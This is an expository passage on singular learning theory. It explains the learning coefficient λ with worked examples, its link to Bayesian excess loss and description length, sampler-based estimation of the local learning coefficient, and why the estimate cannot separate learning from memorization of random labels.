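*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) defines λ formally using an integral. The loss minus its minimum is raised to the power s and integrated over a bounded region of weights, and the result is extended to negative s. The largest value of s at which it becomes infinite is −λ. If the loss is w² and w runs from −1 to 1, the integral is 2/(2s + 1), which becomes infinite at s = −1/2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the integral is 2/(4s + 1), which becomes infinite at s = −1/4, so λ is 1/4.

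If a network has d weights and the loss curves upward in every direction, the volume of weights with loss at most t shrinks like t^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Directions in which the loss stays constant add nothing to λ. In the two-weight network, the loss is at most t when ab is within √(2t) of 1. These weights form a thin strip whose width shrinks like t^(1/2), so λ is 1/2 everywhere along the curve ab = 1, including at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't affect λ.

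The coefficient λ has an exact role in Bayesian learning, which averages the predictions of all weight settings and gives more influence to those that explain the data better. After m examples, the settings that still have much influence have an expected loss within roughly 1/m of the minimum. They occupy a share of the prior proportional to m^(−λ), so identifying that share takes about λ × ln m nats of information. The next example adds about λ/m nats, which is also the expected excess loss on that example. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives both quantities as leading terms of Watanabe's theory for large m and connects them to description length. When the loss curves in every direction, a sender can round each weight to a grid with spacing of about 1/√m, which takes about ½ log₂ m bits per weight, or 7.8 bits for 50,000 examples. A weight with loss w⁴ needs only about half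 as many bits.

For the small Inception network, counting every weight would give a coefficient λ of 824,701 and, with 50,000 examples, an excess loss of about 16.5. For an excess loss of 0.1, λ would have to be about 5,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theory applies as the number of examples grows without limit, and this network has 33 weights per example.

Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole model and the source of its data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines a version for the neighbourhood of one weight setting, so that each trained network can have its own value. To estimate it, a sampler moves the weights by small gradient steps with added noise while a weak force pulls them back toward their trained values. Ignoring that force, each setting v appears with a probability proportional to exp(−k × L(v)), where k = m/ln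 m. The estimate is

λ ≈ k × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network).

For a loss of w², the samples have an average loss of 1/(2k), so the formula gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4k), and the formula gives 1/4. The expression in brackets is an average rise in loss under random perturbations, much like expected sharpness. But expected sharpness fixes the noise in advance, while here the noise adapts to the loss and spreads much farther in flat directions than in sharp ones.

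The estimates depend on how well the sampler works. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the sampler has no guarantee of converging, and that tuning it takes a lot of resources when the true coefficient is unknown. The paper's own algorithm computes the coefficient exactly, but only for polynomials in two variables. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimated the coefficient for networks that show grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. To keep the sampler stable, it changed the step size by a factor of six and the strength of the pull by a factor of five between two experiments on the same question.

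The prediction of λ/m also doesn't apply directly to a trained network. It is about an average over many weight settings, while users run the single network that SGD found. It uses the expected loss on new data, while practical estimates use the training loss, and this difference matters for the random-label test.

Suppose a network with one output fits m examples perfectly under the squared loss. If it has more weights than examples and its outputs on different examples respond to the weights in independent ways, the training loss curves upward in exactly m directions and is flat in all the others. In the limit of a tiny tolerance, the learning coefficient of the training loss is then m/2, or 25,000 for 50,000 examples, whether the labels are true or random, so it can't be used to distinguish learning from memorization. Sampling-based estimates use a larger tolerance, at which networks trained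 on true and random labels may well differ, but these estimates depend on the chosen scale, as finite-scale sharpness does.
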